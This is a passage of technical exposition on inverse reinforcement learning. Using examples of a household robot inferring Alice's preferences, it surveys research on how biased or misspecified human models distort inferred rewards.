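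In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a more cautious standard that never overrules a person's choices. Option A counts as better than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. If Alice had to choose between fixing the tap on day 1 and never fixing it, she would fix it, whether she was asked in advance or on the day. So even this standard implies that a naive Alice ends up with the wrong result. But it doesn't rank day 1 against day 10, because she would choose day 1 if asked in advance but day 10 if asked on day 1.

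O'Donoghue and Rabin had already objected to a similar standard, under which one outcome is better only if the person prefers it at every point in time. They consider this too strict, because a single moment of temptation can block a judgement that the person would endorse at nearly every other time. In the tap example, Alice prefers on day 1 to do the job on day 10, but from day 2 to day 10 she would rather have done it already. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their standard leaves some options unranked, and suggest that researchers could refine it.

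In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends relying on choices because the alternative, inferring a person's underlying objectives, requires assumptions that may be impossible to verify. This is a serious objection to IRL, which infers such objectives. For example, when one of the two gym members goes home, we can say she has failed to follow her real preference only if we already know which of them she is.

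The gym records also give a reason not to favor the plan automatically, because they are consistent with two explanations. Members may have expected 9.5 visits a month because they underestimated temptation, in which case the plan may be a better guide to what they want. Or they may have underestimated how tired they would be after work. In that case, their later choice to stay at home deserves more weight, because it reflects something they didn't know when they signed the contract.

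A robot can avoid the dispute over the tap by doing the repair itself. Alice then has no chore to put off, and she would be glad of the repair on any of the 30 days. But the robot can't exercise for her. If she asks it in the evening to get her out of bed at six for the gym, and at six she tells it to go away, it has to go against one of the two requests.

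## What a wrong human model does to the inferred reward

Alice procrastinates, but the robot assumed she acts promptly. When she left her tap dripping, it therefore inferred that she disliked the drip at most a third as much as she really did. One example doesn't show how typical such errors are. Researchers have studied this by simulating people with known biases and by proving how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the human model is wrong.

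Simulation has an advantage over experiments with volunteers because the experimenter chooses the simulated person's reward function and can score the inferred one against it. This can't be done with volunteers, since nobody knows their true reward functions.

### Simulated people with known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, started from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for calculating how good a state is:

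V(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × (r(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ · V(*s′*))

The value of a state is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, averaged over the possible outcomes, for the best action available. A perfectly rational person uses the equation as it stands. To create biased people, the researchers changed one part at a time:

| Bias | What changes |
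|---|---|
| Random error | She usually picks better actions, but doesn't always pick the best |
| Illusion of control | She thinks the likeliest outcome is more certain than it is |
| Optimism or pessimism | She overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Loss aversion | Large rewards impress her less than they should, and losses weigh more than gains |
| Focus on peaks | She judges a period by its best moment instead of its total |
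| Short-sightedness | She discounts later rewards too much, or ignores everything beyond a few steps |

The experiment used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave a reward when the person left them, and each reward could take four values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person with one of these reward functions took 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer used Bayes' rule to compute each candidate's probability. The calculation was exact, so any error came from the human model or from a lack of evidence.

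The score was the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer assigns to the true reward function. Lower scores are better. An observer who considers all 64 candidates equally likely scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

The observer did very badly when it treated people with other biases as Boltzmann-rational. The damage was much larger than the differences between one bias and another, and sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. The robot that watched Alice's pans for thirty days is an extreme case of evidence making an observer confident of something false. If she would really prefer them in the lower cupboard, the robot that treated every day as a fresh choice would have a log loss of 30, compared with 0.69 for a robot that ignored the kitchen and gave the truth a probability of 50%.

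A small gridworld shows how short-sightedness can mislead the observer. The person can reach a small reward nearby or a larger one further off. She looks only a few steps ahead, so she doesn't consider the larger reward and walks to the small one. The observer assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, and a Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the two rewards were nearly equal, so the observer concludes that they are.

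In many cases, the observer did better than under the Boltzmann assumption if it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, heavy discounting and a fixed limit on how far ahead the person looks. This is encouraging for a household robot, which might reasonably guess that Alice puts things off but couldn't know her exact *b*. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the observer knew roughly which one. Alice has several at once, and a robot looking at her cupboard door doesn't know whether procrastination or neglect explains what it sees.

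### How a bias can help the observer

For every bias except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found at least one strength at which a biased person, correctly modelled, revealed more in 30 steps than a rational person did. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from.

A choice between two mugs shows why this is possible. Suppose Alice prefers the blue mug to the white one by 1, 2 or 3 points. If she is perfectly rational, she takes the blue mug every morning in all three cases, so the robot never learns how strong her preference is. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she takes it on 73%, 88% or 95% of mornings, so the robot can work out the strength by counting how often she chooses each mug. Chan and colleagues use a similar example to prove that noisy behaviour can completely identify a reward function in cases where perfectly rational behaviour reveals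 nothing about it.

In the random environments, optimists revealed the most. The second-best setting was labeled an illusion of control, but at that strength the person had the opposite bias and believed that an action's two possible outcomes were almost equally likely. The researchers picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, so the results show that some biases can help but give little evidence of whether people's actual biases do.

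Another test of the idea used a simulated driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, without losing speed. The four candidate reward functions differed in how much the driver cared about speed. An observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer learned almost nothing, with a log loss of 1.383. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the log loss fell to 0.690.

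The far-sighted driver merged between the two cars however much it cared about speed. The short-sighted driver also merged if it cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if it cared a lot. The log losses closely fit this account. If two of the four reward functions lead to overtaking and two to merging, watching the drive rules out half of them and leaves a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. With five steps of planning, the log loss was 0.824, which is what we would expect if only the strongest desire for speed led to overtaking.

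In a second version of the test, an algorithm searched for the single best estimate of the reward weights. It also did better with short-sighted drivers, but the researchers started the search from the true weights, so this result is weak evidence of how well the algorithm would do without that help.

Procrastination could be informative in the same way. If a consistent Alice has fixed the tap, the robot learns only that a day without the drip is worth at least 1/3 of a point to her. If the robot knows that she is naive, with *b* = 0.5, it can infer from the repair that each day without the drip is worth at least 10 points, because otherwise she would have put the job off. Her bias makes a repair much stronger evidence that she minds the drip, and the lack of a repair much weaker evidence that she doesn't.

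To benefit from this, the observer needs a precise model of the bias. An observer who wrongly took Alice for a naive procrastinator would see a repaired tap and greatly overestimate how much she cared about fixing it. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might work for a demonstration, but it can't be done for a house that somebody has already lived in.

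### The wrong list of options

The robot can model correctly how Alice chooses and still infer the wrong preferences because it is wrong about which options she has. For example, it sees that her living-room carpet has worn through to the backing and infers that she doesn't mind, when in fact her lease forbids her to replace it or she can't afford to.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, call the list of options a person really had her *choice set*. If *c* is her choice and C is the set, the Boltzmann formula becomes

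P(*c* | θ, C) = exp(β · r(*c*)) / Σ over *c′* in C of exp(β · r(*c′*))

where r(*c*) is the expected reward of option *c* under θ. A wrong C changes the sum in the denominator. Suppose the robot thinks Alice could have bought a new carpet, and compares two hypotheses. In one she would gain 3 points from a new carpet, after paying for it, and in the other she prefers the old one by 1 point. With β = 1, she keeps the old carpet with probability 5% under the first hypothesis and 73% under the second, so the worn carpet favours the second by 15 to 1. But if keeping it was her only option, she was certain to keep it under either hypothesis, and the carpet is no evidence at all.

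Alice's choice set also excludes options that never occurred to her. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, although a cheaper and fuller packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Likewise, if Alice has never thought about the high shelf, wiping the dusty vase on it was not among her options.

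The researchers tested different kinds of error in four gridworlds containing a goal and areas of lava. A simulated person picked the best route from her own list, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. They then measured the *regret*, which is how much true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list instead of the right one. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points. Each average comes from 24 cases:

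| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | does both | about 0 |
| No | adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | does both | 2.06 |

A negative regret means that the wrong list helped. This can happen when an extra option that the person seems to have rejected makes the robot more confident of something that happens to be true. The first two figures are equal in size and opposite in sign because the cases are the same with the lists swapped. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero whenever each error is as likely as its reverse and the person would make the same choice from either list.

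The worn carpet belongs in the fourth row, where the robot's list includes an option that Alice would have preferred but didn't have. Errors in the fifth row were worse on average, with a mean regret of 2.06, though a few very large regrets account for much of that. The median regret was zero in every row, and the largest was 24.7. The very large regrets occur when the person's choice is the worst item on the robot's list. For example, Alice's landlord might offer her two ugly carpets, and she takes the less ugly one. If the robot doesn't know about the other ugly carpet and believes she turned down several handsome ones, it will infer that she likes ugly carpets when she actually dislikes them.

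Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards a long list of options, because it is then less likely to leave out the alternatives that make a poor choice understandable. A long list protects against the worst errors, but it doesn't help with the carpet, where the extra option causes the mistake. They also treat a whole room as an implicit choice, so overestimating T lengthens the list too, by adding rooms that Alice had no time to produce. But their experiments covered only demonstrated routes, so we don't know how large these errors would be for rooms.

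### A limit on the damage

A simulation shows only what happens in the cases tested. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether the inferred reward is guaranteed to be only slightly wrong when the human model is only slightly wrong.

They measured the error in the model by its *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the person's real behaviour:

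D = Σ over actions *a* of π\*(*a*) × ln( π\*(*a*) / π̃(*a*) )

Here π\* is the person's real probability of taking each action, and π̃ is the model's predicted probability. D is zero when the two match. If Alice walks around the vase 88% of the time and the model predicts 73%, D is about 0.07. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true weights θ\* and the inferred weights θ̃.

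Their first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, such as turning a dial, a small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred weights. However small an error we allow in the model, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation and was more likely to take the observed actions than any others, but whose true weights are far from the inferred ones. The squared error in the weights is more than half of the largest that their range allows.

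For example, suppose a robot finds a heater dial that runs from 0 (cool) to 1 (warm) set to 1, and infers that Alice likes warmth. Alice behaves as the robot's model predicts, except that if she likes the cold, she is strongly drawn to a tiny range of settings ending at 1. If that range is small enough, she hardly ever sets the dial there, so the model describes nearly everything she does. But the robot found the dial in that range, so its inference may be wrong. Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived, because the quirk has to coincide with the exact actions in the robot's data. That seems right, since real habits and biases don't depend on what a robot will later observe.

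Their second theorem gives the guarantee, on two conditions. The data must single out one reward function, and both the real and the assumed behaviour must be *strongly log-concave*. The theorem then says

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2 / *c*) × average of D

so halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The constant *c* describes how sharply behaviour responds to the weights. Strong log-concavity means that if we plot the logarithm of any action's probability against the weights, the curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least *c*.

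With unlimited data, the reasoning is short:

1. The robot picks the weights θ̃ that make the observed behaviour most probable. Because its model is wrong, even the true weights θ\* fall short of a perfect fit, by exactly D.
2. No weights can do better than a perfect fit, so θ̃ fits better than θ\* by D at most.
3. Strong log-concavity says that weights at a distance *d* from the best-fitting ones must fit worse by at least *c* · *d*² / 2.
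4. So *c* · *d*² / 2 is no more than D, and *d*² is no more than 2D / *c*.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person switch to vanilla. Many kinds of behaviour meet this condition, but they found a simple exception in a grid of nine squares, where moving up is best when a reward is small or large and wrong when it is in between.

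The condition also fails whenever behaviour doesn't respond to a weight at all. For a vase in a corner that Alice never visits, the curve is flat, so no positive *c* exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Ten people landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues checked their guarantee in simulations before testing it with people. In three gridworlds, they simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip off course, and others who discounted the future too heavily. In each case, small errors in the human model went with small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same in *Lunar Lander*, a computer game about landing a spacecraft, both for simulated players with mistaken ideas about the engine and for players who were still learning.

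They then collected games from ten real people. The reward to be inferred was the position of the pad, which the researchers already knew. People tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off centre. A robot that assumed skilled play would tend to infer that the pad was near the crash site.

The researchers trained a single model to imitate all ten players and treated its behaviour as the real human behaviour. They gave the observer human models that mixed this imitation with near-perfect play in different proportions. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the share of imitation rose.

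This is evidence that real human errors needn't be as damaging as the contrived quirk. But each improved model added something true about the players. Adding present bias to a model of someone who is really just forgetful might not bring the same improvement. Pooling ten people into one average player also hides the differences between them, and a household robot has to deal with one particular person.

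The theorem's numbers are also too loose to reassure us about large biases. For a person who discounts the future with factor γ\* when the robot assumes γ̃, Hong and colleagues prove that

average of D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × R × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

where R is the largest reward, positive or negative, available in one step. With 4 actions, R = 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true γ of 0.9, the limit is

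2 × 4 × 1 × 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 720

A limit of 720 is too loose to be useful, because D can't get much above 201 anyway. With these numbers, the values of two actions never differ by more than 200, so the model never gives any action a probability much below e⁻²⁰¹. Even a person who always took the action the model rated least likely would have a D of only about 201. The limit on the reward error is 720 multiplied by 2 / *c*, which is even looser if *c* is small. The formula becomes useful when the robot is nearly right. If it assumes γ = 0.91, the limit on D is about 9, while the largest possible D is about 23.

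### A tiny error about patience

Skalse and Abate (2023) reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked when a robot with the wrong human model and unlimited data would still infer the right preferences. A robot that assumes perfect rationality has no protection against any error in its model. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann model does better. It will correctly infer which behaviour is best as long as the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other, even if her mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

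This makes the difference between noise and habit precise. If Alice hangs the dishcloth in the right place on most days, the pattern of her lapses doesn't matter. But the condition fails if she leaves the pans in the wrong cupboard nearly every day, and more observation will only reinforce the mistaken inference.

Even when the condition holds, the robot may be wrong about how the second-best and third-best behaviours compare. To get the whole ranking right, it can be wrong only about β. An error in the discount factor γ can make it wrong even about which behaviour is best. Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee a nearly correct result, although they had presumed in 2023 that it would lead to one.

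The reason is *potential shaping*, a way of changing a reward function without changing what the person does. We give each state a number Φ, and add a term to the reward for every move from one state to the next:

R₂(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = R₁(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ · Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose Φ is 1,000 for sitting in an armchair and 0 everywhere else, and that Alice's γ is 0.9. Sitting down then gives her 900 extra points, and getting up loses her 1,000. If she gets up one step later, the discounted total is 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. The extra points cancel out however long she stays, so she behaves as though the armchair had no extra reward.

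Alice's rewards for sitting down and getting up cancel only if her γ is exactly 0.9. At γ = 0.91, the same rewards add up to −10. A robot that assumes 0.91 and sees that Alice is indifferent to the armchair may infer that it gives her no reward, although her actual reward function, combined with the robot's γ, implies that she should avoid the chair. The robot could also explain her indifference by a reward of 910 for sitting down and a loss of 1,000 for getting up. If it then used these numbers with the correct γ of 0.9, it would value every sit at 10 points. If all the rewards were a million times larger, the same error of 0.01 in γ would produce a mistake of ten million points.

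To measure such mistakes, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a distance called STARC. They object to the ordinary distance between reward functions, which Hong and colleagues used, because it can be large when two people rank everything identically and tiny when they rank everything in opposite ways. STARC removes the differences that don't matter:

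1. Take all the reward functions that differ from the original only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.
2. Keep the smallest of these, and scale it to length 1.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and halve the distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all possible behaviour in the same order, and 1 if they rank it in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them.

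Their theorem covers every human model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including perfect rationality, the Boltzmann model and the causal-entropy model in RLSP. If the assumed γ differs at all from the true one, then in any environment where actions make a difference, no such model can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about the transition rules, such as how fast dust settles.

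A further theorem shows that a small error in predicted behaviour can come with a large error in the reward. Alice takes the blue mug on 50.025% of mornings if she prefers it by 0.001 points, and on 49.975% if she prefers the white one by the same amount. Nobody could tell these rates apart in practice, yet the two preferences are opposites, and STARC puts them at the maximum distance of 1. This part of the result is less alarming than it sounds, because Alice loses only 0.001 points if a robot hands her the wrong mug.

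### How both results can be true

Hong and colleagues prove that small errors in the human model cause only limited errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor γ can make the inferred reward badly wrong. The two results are compatible because they allow different sets of reward functions.

Potential shaping changes the reward function without changing behaviour. If Alice's possible reward functions include shaped versions of one another, the data can't distinguish between them, and the curve is flat where Hong and colleagues need it to bend downwards. Their two conditions therefore exclude the examples in which a wrong γ is so dangerous. Skalse and Abate argue that the first condition fails in most real cases and that Hong and colleagues never established when to expect the second to hold. Hong and colleagues largely concede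 this.

Skalse and Abate also ask for a different kind of guarantee, one that must hold whatever the true reward function is, so a single strange reward function is enough to refute it. The limit from Hong and colleagues depends on *c* and weakens as the largest possible reward grows, so it is no help if the reward for an armchair could be in the millions.

Suppose Alice can spend 1 point of effort today on a job that will bring her 3 points in five days, and her daily discount factor γ is 0.9. The job looks worth 0.59 × 3 − 1 = 0.77 points to her, and she chooses accordingly. If a household robot knows the effort and needs to infer only the benefit, it will estimate the benefit at 2.84 points if it assumes γ = 0.91, and at 1.86 if it assumes γ = 0.99. Both estimates are too low but have the right sign, and the smaller error in γ leads to the smaller error in the reward.

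The armchair problem arises only if the robot considers reward functions with enormous rewards and penalties that almost cancel, and few people value furniture that way. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may remove some of their negative results, and in 2023 they gave an example in which only one kind of move ever earns a reward. But the restriction may also exclude Alice's true reward function. A robot that considered only whether vases are whole would avoid the armchair problem, but it could never learn that she wants her cupboard door repaired.

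### A wrong β changes the scale

In all these results, a wrong β is relatively harmless. β and the reward appear only multiplied together in the Boltzmann formula, so a robot that assumes twice the true β will infer rewards half the true size, which leaves the ranking of Alice's preferences unchanged.

The scale still matters when the robot combines the inferred reward with another reward. Suppose that breaking the vase is worth −3 to Alice and her true β is 1, but the robot assumes β is 4. It will infer a penalty of only 0.75. If its instructions deduct 1 point for the longer walk, it will take the shorter path and break the vase. A designer could compensate by adjusting RLSP's balancing factor λ, but would need to know how far off the assumed β was.

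A November 2026 analysis puts a limit on this kind of loss. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a robot that chooses the settings in which an expert will demonstrate a task. They first assume that the robot knows how noisy the expert is, and then ask what happens if it is mistaken. The expert's loss, judged by the true reward function and the noise level that the robot assumes, is at most

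(true β / assumed β − 1)² × K

where K depends on how sensitive the best behaviour is to the reward. If the true β is 10% below the assumed one, the limit is 1% of K. If it is 50% below, the limit is 25% of K.

Villin and colleagues show that the robot inherits this loss, up to a constant factor, on top of the ordinary error from having too few demonstrations. More demonstrations reduce only the ordinary error. The result also covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal of the task, provided that some reward function close to the true one explains everything the expert does. Habit and procrastination may not meet this condition, because a reward function that explains why Alice never repairs the door would have to imply that she doesn't want it repaired.

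### From full behaviour to a single room

These theorems assume that the robot sees what the person does in each situation, usually with unlimited data. A robot in Alice's hall sees only one result of many unseen actions, so none of the theorems covers inference from a single state.

The result about β carries over directly. The probability of each possible past depends only on β multiplied by θ, so the probability of the room does too. In the basket example, where the best estimate with β = 1 was about 0.4 per apple, a robot that assumed β = 2 would arrive at about 0.2. (A prior belief about the size of the weights would change this somewhat.)

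The negative result about γ probably also applies when the robot sees only the state of the room. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model's guarantee fails when the robot sees a person's whole policy, it also fails when the robot sees only something calculated from that policy, such as the probability of finding the room in a given state. The match with RLSP isn't exact, because RLSP counts a fixed number of steps and doesn't discount. RLSP also assigns rewards to states, using a short list of features, so it can't reward the act of sitting down or penalize getting up. That may protect it from the armchair problem, but if Alice does discount the future, RLSP's human model is still wrong.

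The guarantee from Hong and colleagues is less likely to hold. It requires each action to depend on the weights in a simple way, and several very different pasts can produce the same room. Suppose the robot finds an empty fruit bowl. Alice may dislike fruit and never buy it, or she may love fruit and eat it as fast as she buys it. If she liked it moderately, there would probably be a few apples left. An empty bowl is therefore likely when she cares very little about fruit, unlikely when she cares somewhat, and likely again when she cares a lot, a pattern that strong log-concavity rules out. The robot has two good explanations, and a small error in its model of how often Alice goes shopping could make it choose the wrong one.

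## Whether the bias can be learned from behaviour

A robot with the wrong model of Alice can badly misjudge what she wants, so it would help if it could learn how she is biased by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify her biases. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, the rule that turns what she wants into what she does. The planner is a complete human model, including every habit and bias. The robot sees only the behaviour that the two produce together, which is like knowing that two numbers add up to ten without knowing either of them.

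### One dripping tap, five explanations

Suppose the robot finds that Alice has left her tap dripping for a month. All of these explanations fit:

| How Alice plans | What she wants | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps putting the job off until tomorrow | The tap repaired | Repair it |
| She always does what is best for her | To leave the tap alone | Leave it |
| She always does what is worst for her | The tap repaired | Repair it |
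| She leaves taps alone whatever she wants | Could be anything | Unclear |
| She acts like a procrastinator with the opposite wishes | A dripping tap | Leave it |

The robot could construct the second explanation mechanically for anybody. It gives one point to whatever Alice does in each situation and none to the alternatives, which makes her perfectly rational. If it then reverses the points and assumes she picks the lowest-scoring action instead of the highest, the same behaviour is always the worst available by her own preferences.

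More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the robot knows what Alice would do in every possible situation. If a plumber offered to mend the tap for free, she would accept, but this doesn't prove that she wants it mended, because a perfectly rational Alice might enjoy both leaving taps alone and accepting offers from plumbers. Whatever the robot does for Alice, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

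The Boltzmann formula contains the same ambiguity. An error in the size of β only rescales the inferred reward, but the wrong sign reverses every inferred preference. Someone with β = −1 who dislikes apples would fill a basket exactly as someone with β = 1 who likes them. With β fixed at −1, RLSP would have inferred from the two apples that Alice dislikes apples.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

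Most people would dismiss the stranger explanations of the tap as far-fetched, and scientists often choose between theories by preferring the simplest. This principle is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They then reason as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit Alice's behaviour also provide a program for that behaviour, which is to run the planner on the reward function. So the shortest program for her behaviour is hardly longer than the simplest explanation of it.
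2. A few extra lines turn a program for her behaviour into one of the strange explanations. For example, the planner could be "ignore the reward function and do this".
3. The strange explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

Reversing an explanation also takes only two minus signs, one on the preferences and one on the planner. An explanation in which Alice wants her tap repaired is therefore about as simple as one in which she wants it to drip and has the opposite planner. These results assume a programming language in which such small changes need little code. Designing a language that expresses the true explanation in a single character would require already knowing that explanation.

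Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any sensible explanation is more complicated than the strange ones. A full account of a person's biases has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For instance, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The blog post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* similarly argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so some of that information has to come from elsewhere.

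Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the Alice who ignores her own wishes is still among the simplest explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude the extreme cases, but not mixtures of them.

One could object that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists also have to divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and preferring simple laws has served them well. Perhaps a better notion of simplicity would favour sensible planners in the same way. But it would still have to separate each explanation from its opposite, and the two are almost equally simple because they differ only by two minus signs.

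### What the robot has to assume

Inferring preferences from behaviour also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which observation alone can't supply. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of them, because they routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree. The near-optimality assumption, for example, rules out the Alice who always does her worst, but it also rules out the procrastinator.

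The post *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple normative assumption can pick out even a very complicated reward function. The assumption that people don't systematically aim for what they hate is short, and hardly anyone would dispute it.

The robot can learn from psychology which biases to expect, but psychology relies on normative assumptions too. Experimenters have measured procrastination and habit in detail, but an experimenter who calls a choice a mistake has already decided what the person wanted. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same gym visits, so economists could say that gym members lost money. Other cases are less clear. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a famous puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

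Asking Alice runs into the same difficulty, at least in theory. Her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that ignores her wishes could still make her say that she would love the tap repaired. To learn from her answer, the robot has to assume that people usually say what they want. That assumption is reasonable, so the theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. It shows that a robot needs some assumptions, but a few weak ones may let it learn a lot.

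It would also be informative to see how Alice reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine her playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is even stronger, and she stays in. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be taking his confidence as a sign that she will. Her decision fits both motives, though they are opposites. Reading the program in her head would show whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if we already knew which parts of the program represented the cards, the odds and Bob.

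### Learning how simulated people plan

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much an observer could learn with a few assumptions of this kind. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This is a strong assumption about real people, since Alice might answer letters the day they arrive but never mend a door.

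They then tried two settings. In one, the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. It uses those tasks to learn how the person plans, then applies the learned planner to infer what the person wants in the others. In the other setting, the observer never knows what the person wants but assumes people are close to optimal. It starts with a planner trained on perfectly rational behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together until they fit what the person does.

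The planner was a neural network whose structure resembles repeated use of the Bellman equation. It was *differentiable*, which means the observer could calculate how a small change in the reward function would change the predicted behaviour. The observer could therefore adjust the rewards, step by step, until the predictions matched the real behaviour.

Each test used a random gridworld of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or penalty on seven of the squares. One simulated person was perfectly rational. The others were a naive procrastinator, a sophisticated procrastinator, a person who considered only nearby rewards, one who underestimated the risk of slipping sideways, and one who overestimated it. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. The observer was given 8,000 complete policies for each person and, in the first setting, the rewards for 7,000 of them.

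The score was the share of the possible reward that somebody would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function. These are the averages over the twelve people:

| How the observer models the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near-optimal | 86.4% |
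| Learns planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner improved on the Boltzmann assumption by about ten points when some rewards were known and by about seven when none were. The seven-point gain is weak evidence that the observer learned biases, because picking the better of the two fixed assumptions for each person would have averaged 85.7%. Without known rewards, the observer seems to have learned mainly whether the person was noisy. It learned more when some rewards were known, and its score for the noisy procrastinators rose from about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption to almost 99%.

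The failure in the last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem well. Without the near-optimal start, the observer's inferences about rewards were almost worthless, but it predicted behaviour better. When the experimenters moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near-optimal.

Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the gains and blamed the neural network, which only approximates planning. For the perfectly rational person, an exact planning calculation scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. The researchers concluded that the observer lost more by approximating planning than it gained by learning the bias. But the perfectly rational person is the exact calculation's best case. Its average over all twelve people was only 71.9%, because random slips sharply lowered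 its score.

For the six people without noise, the exact calculation averaged about 96%, although five of them had systematic biases. An observer only had to find the best square and stay there to do well in this task, and most of the biased people revealed where it was. The biases therefore did less damage than procrastination does in Alice's case, where she never gets the tap repaired.

### Learning from people whose wishes are known

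An observer that knows what some people want could also skip the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour. The training data consist of many tasks, each with examples of what somebody did and a list of states labelled with their true reward. One part of the network condenses the behaviour into a summary of the task, and another predicts a state's reward from the state and the summary.

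If the method were applied to homes, and the training data showed that people with a dripping tap and a new washer on the windowsill usually want the tap repaired, the network could learn this like any other pattern, without a theory of procrastination.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the predicted reward approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by each one's probability given the behaviour. A robot that plans with this average does as well as anyone could with the same evidence, because the expected value of a plan under uncertain rewards equals its value under the average reward. Suppose that, of the people who leave a tap dripping, 60% would gain 10 points from a repair and 40% would gain nothing. The network would predict 6 points, so a robot should make the repair even if doing so subtracts 2 points. The effort would be wasted on 40% of these people,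 but the robot can't tell which ones from the tap alone.

The proof requires a network flexible enough to represent the right answer, training that finds the best fit, and labelled states that cover every state the robot might encounter. Most importantly, people must behave the same way when the robot is used as they did during training. A network trained in owner-occupied homes could go wrong in a rented flat where only the landlord may touch the plumbing.

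The main tests used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target or carry an object to it. Some demonstrations were deliberately bad, with the arm moving mostly at random, reaching for the wrong place, or circling a point away from the target. In one test, the arm only gestured towards the target and never picked anything up. From these gestures, the network inferred rewards that let a newly trained arm cover 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress.

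Consistent errors did less harm to inference than random ones. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its target, an observer who has learned the pattern can identify the target perfectly. A bias this consistent would not prevent an observer from inferring preferences from the state of a house either. Procrastination is harder to account for, because people who want the tap repaired and people who don't care can both leave it unrepaired.

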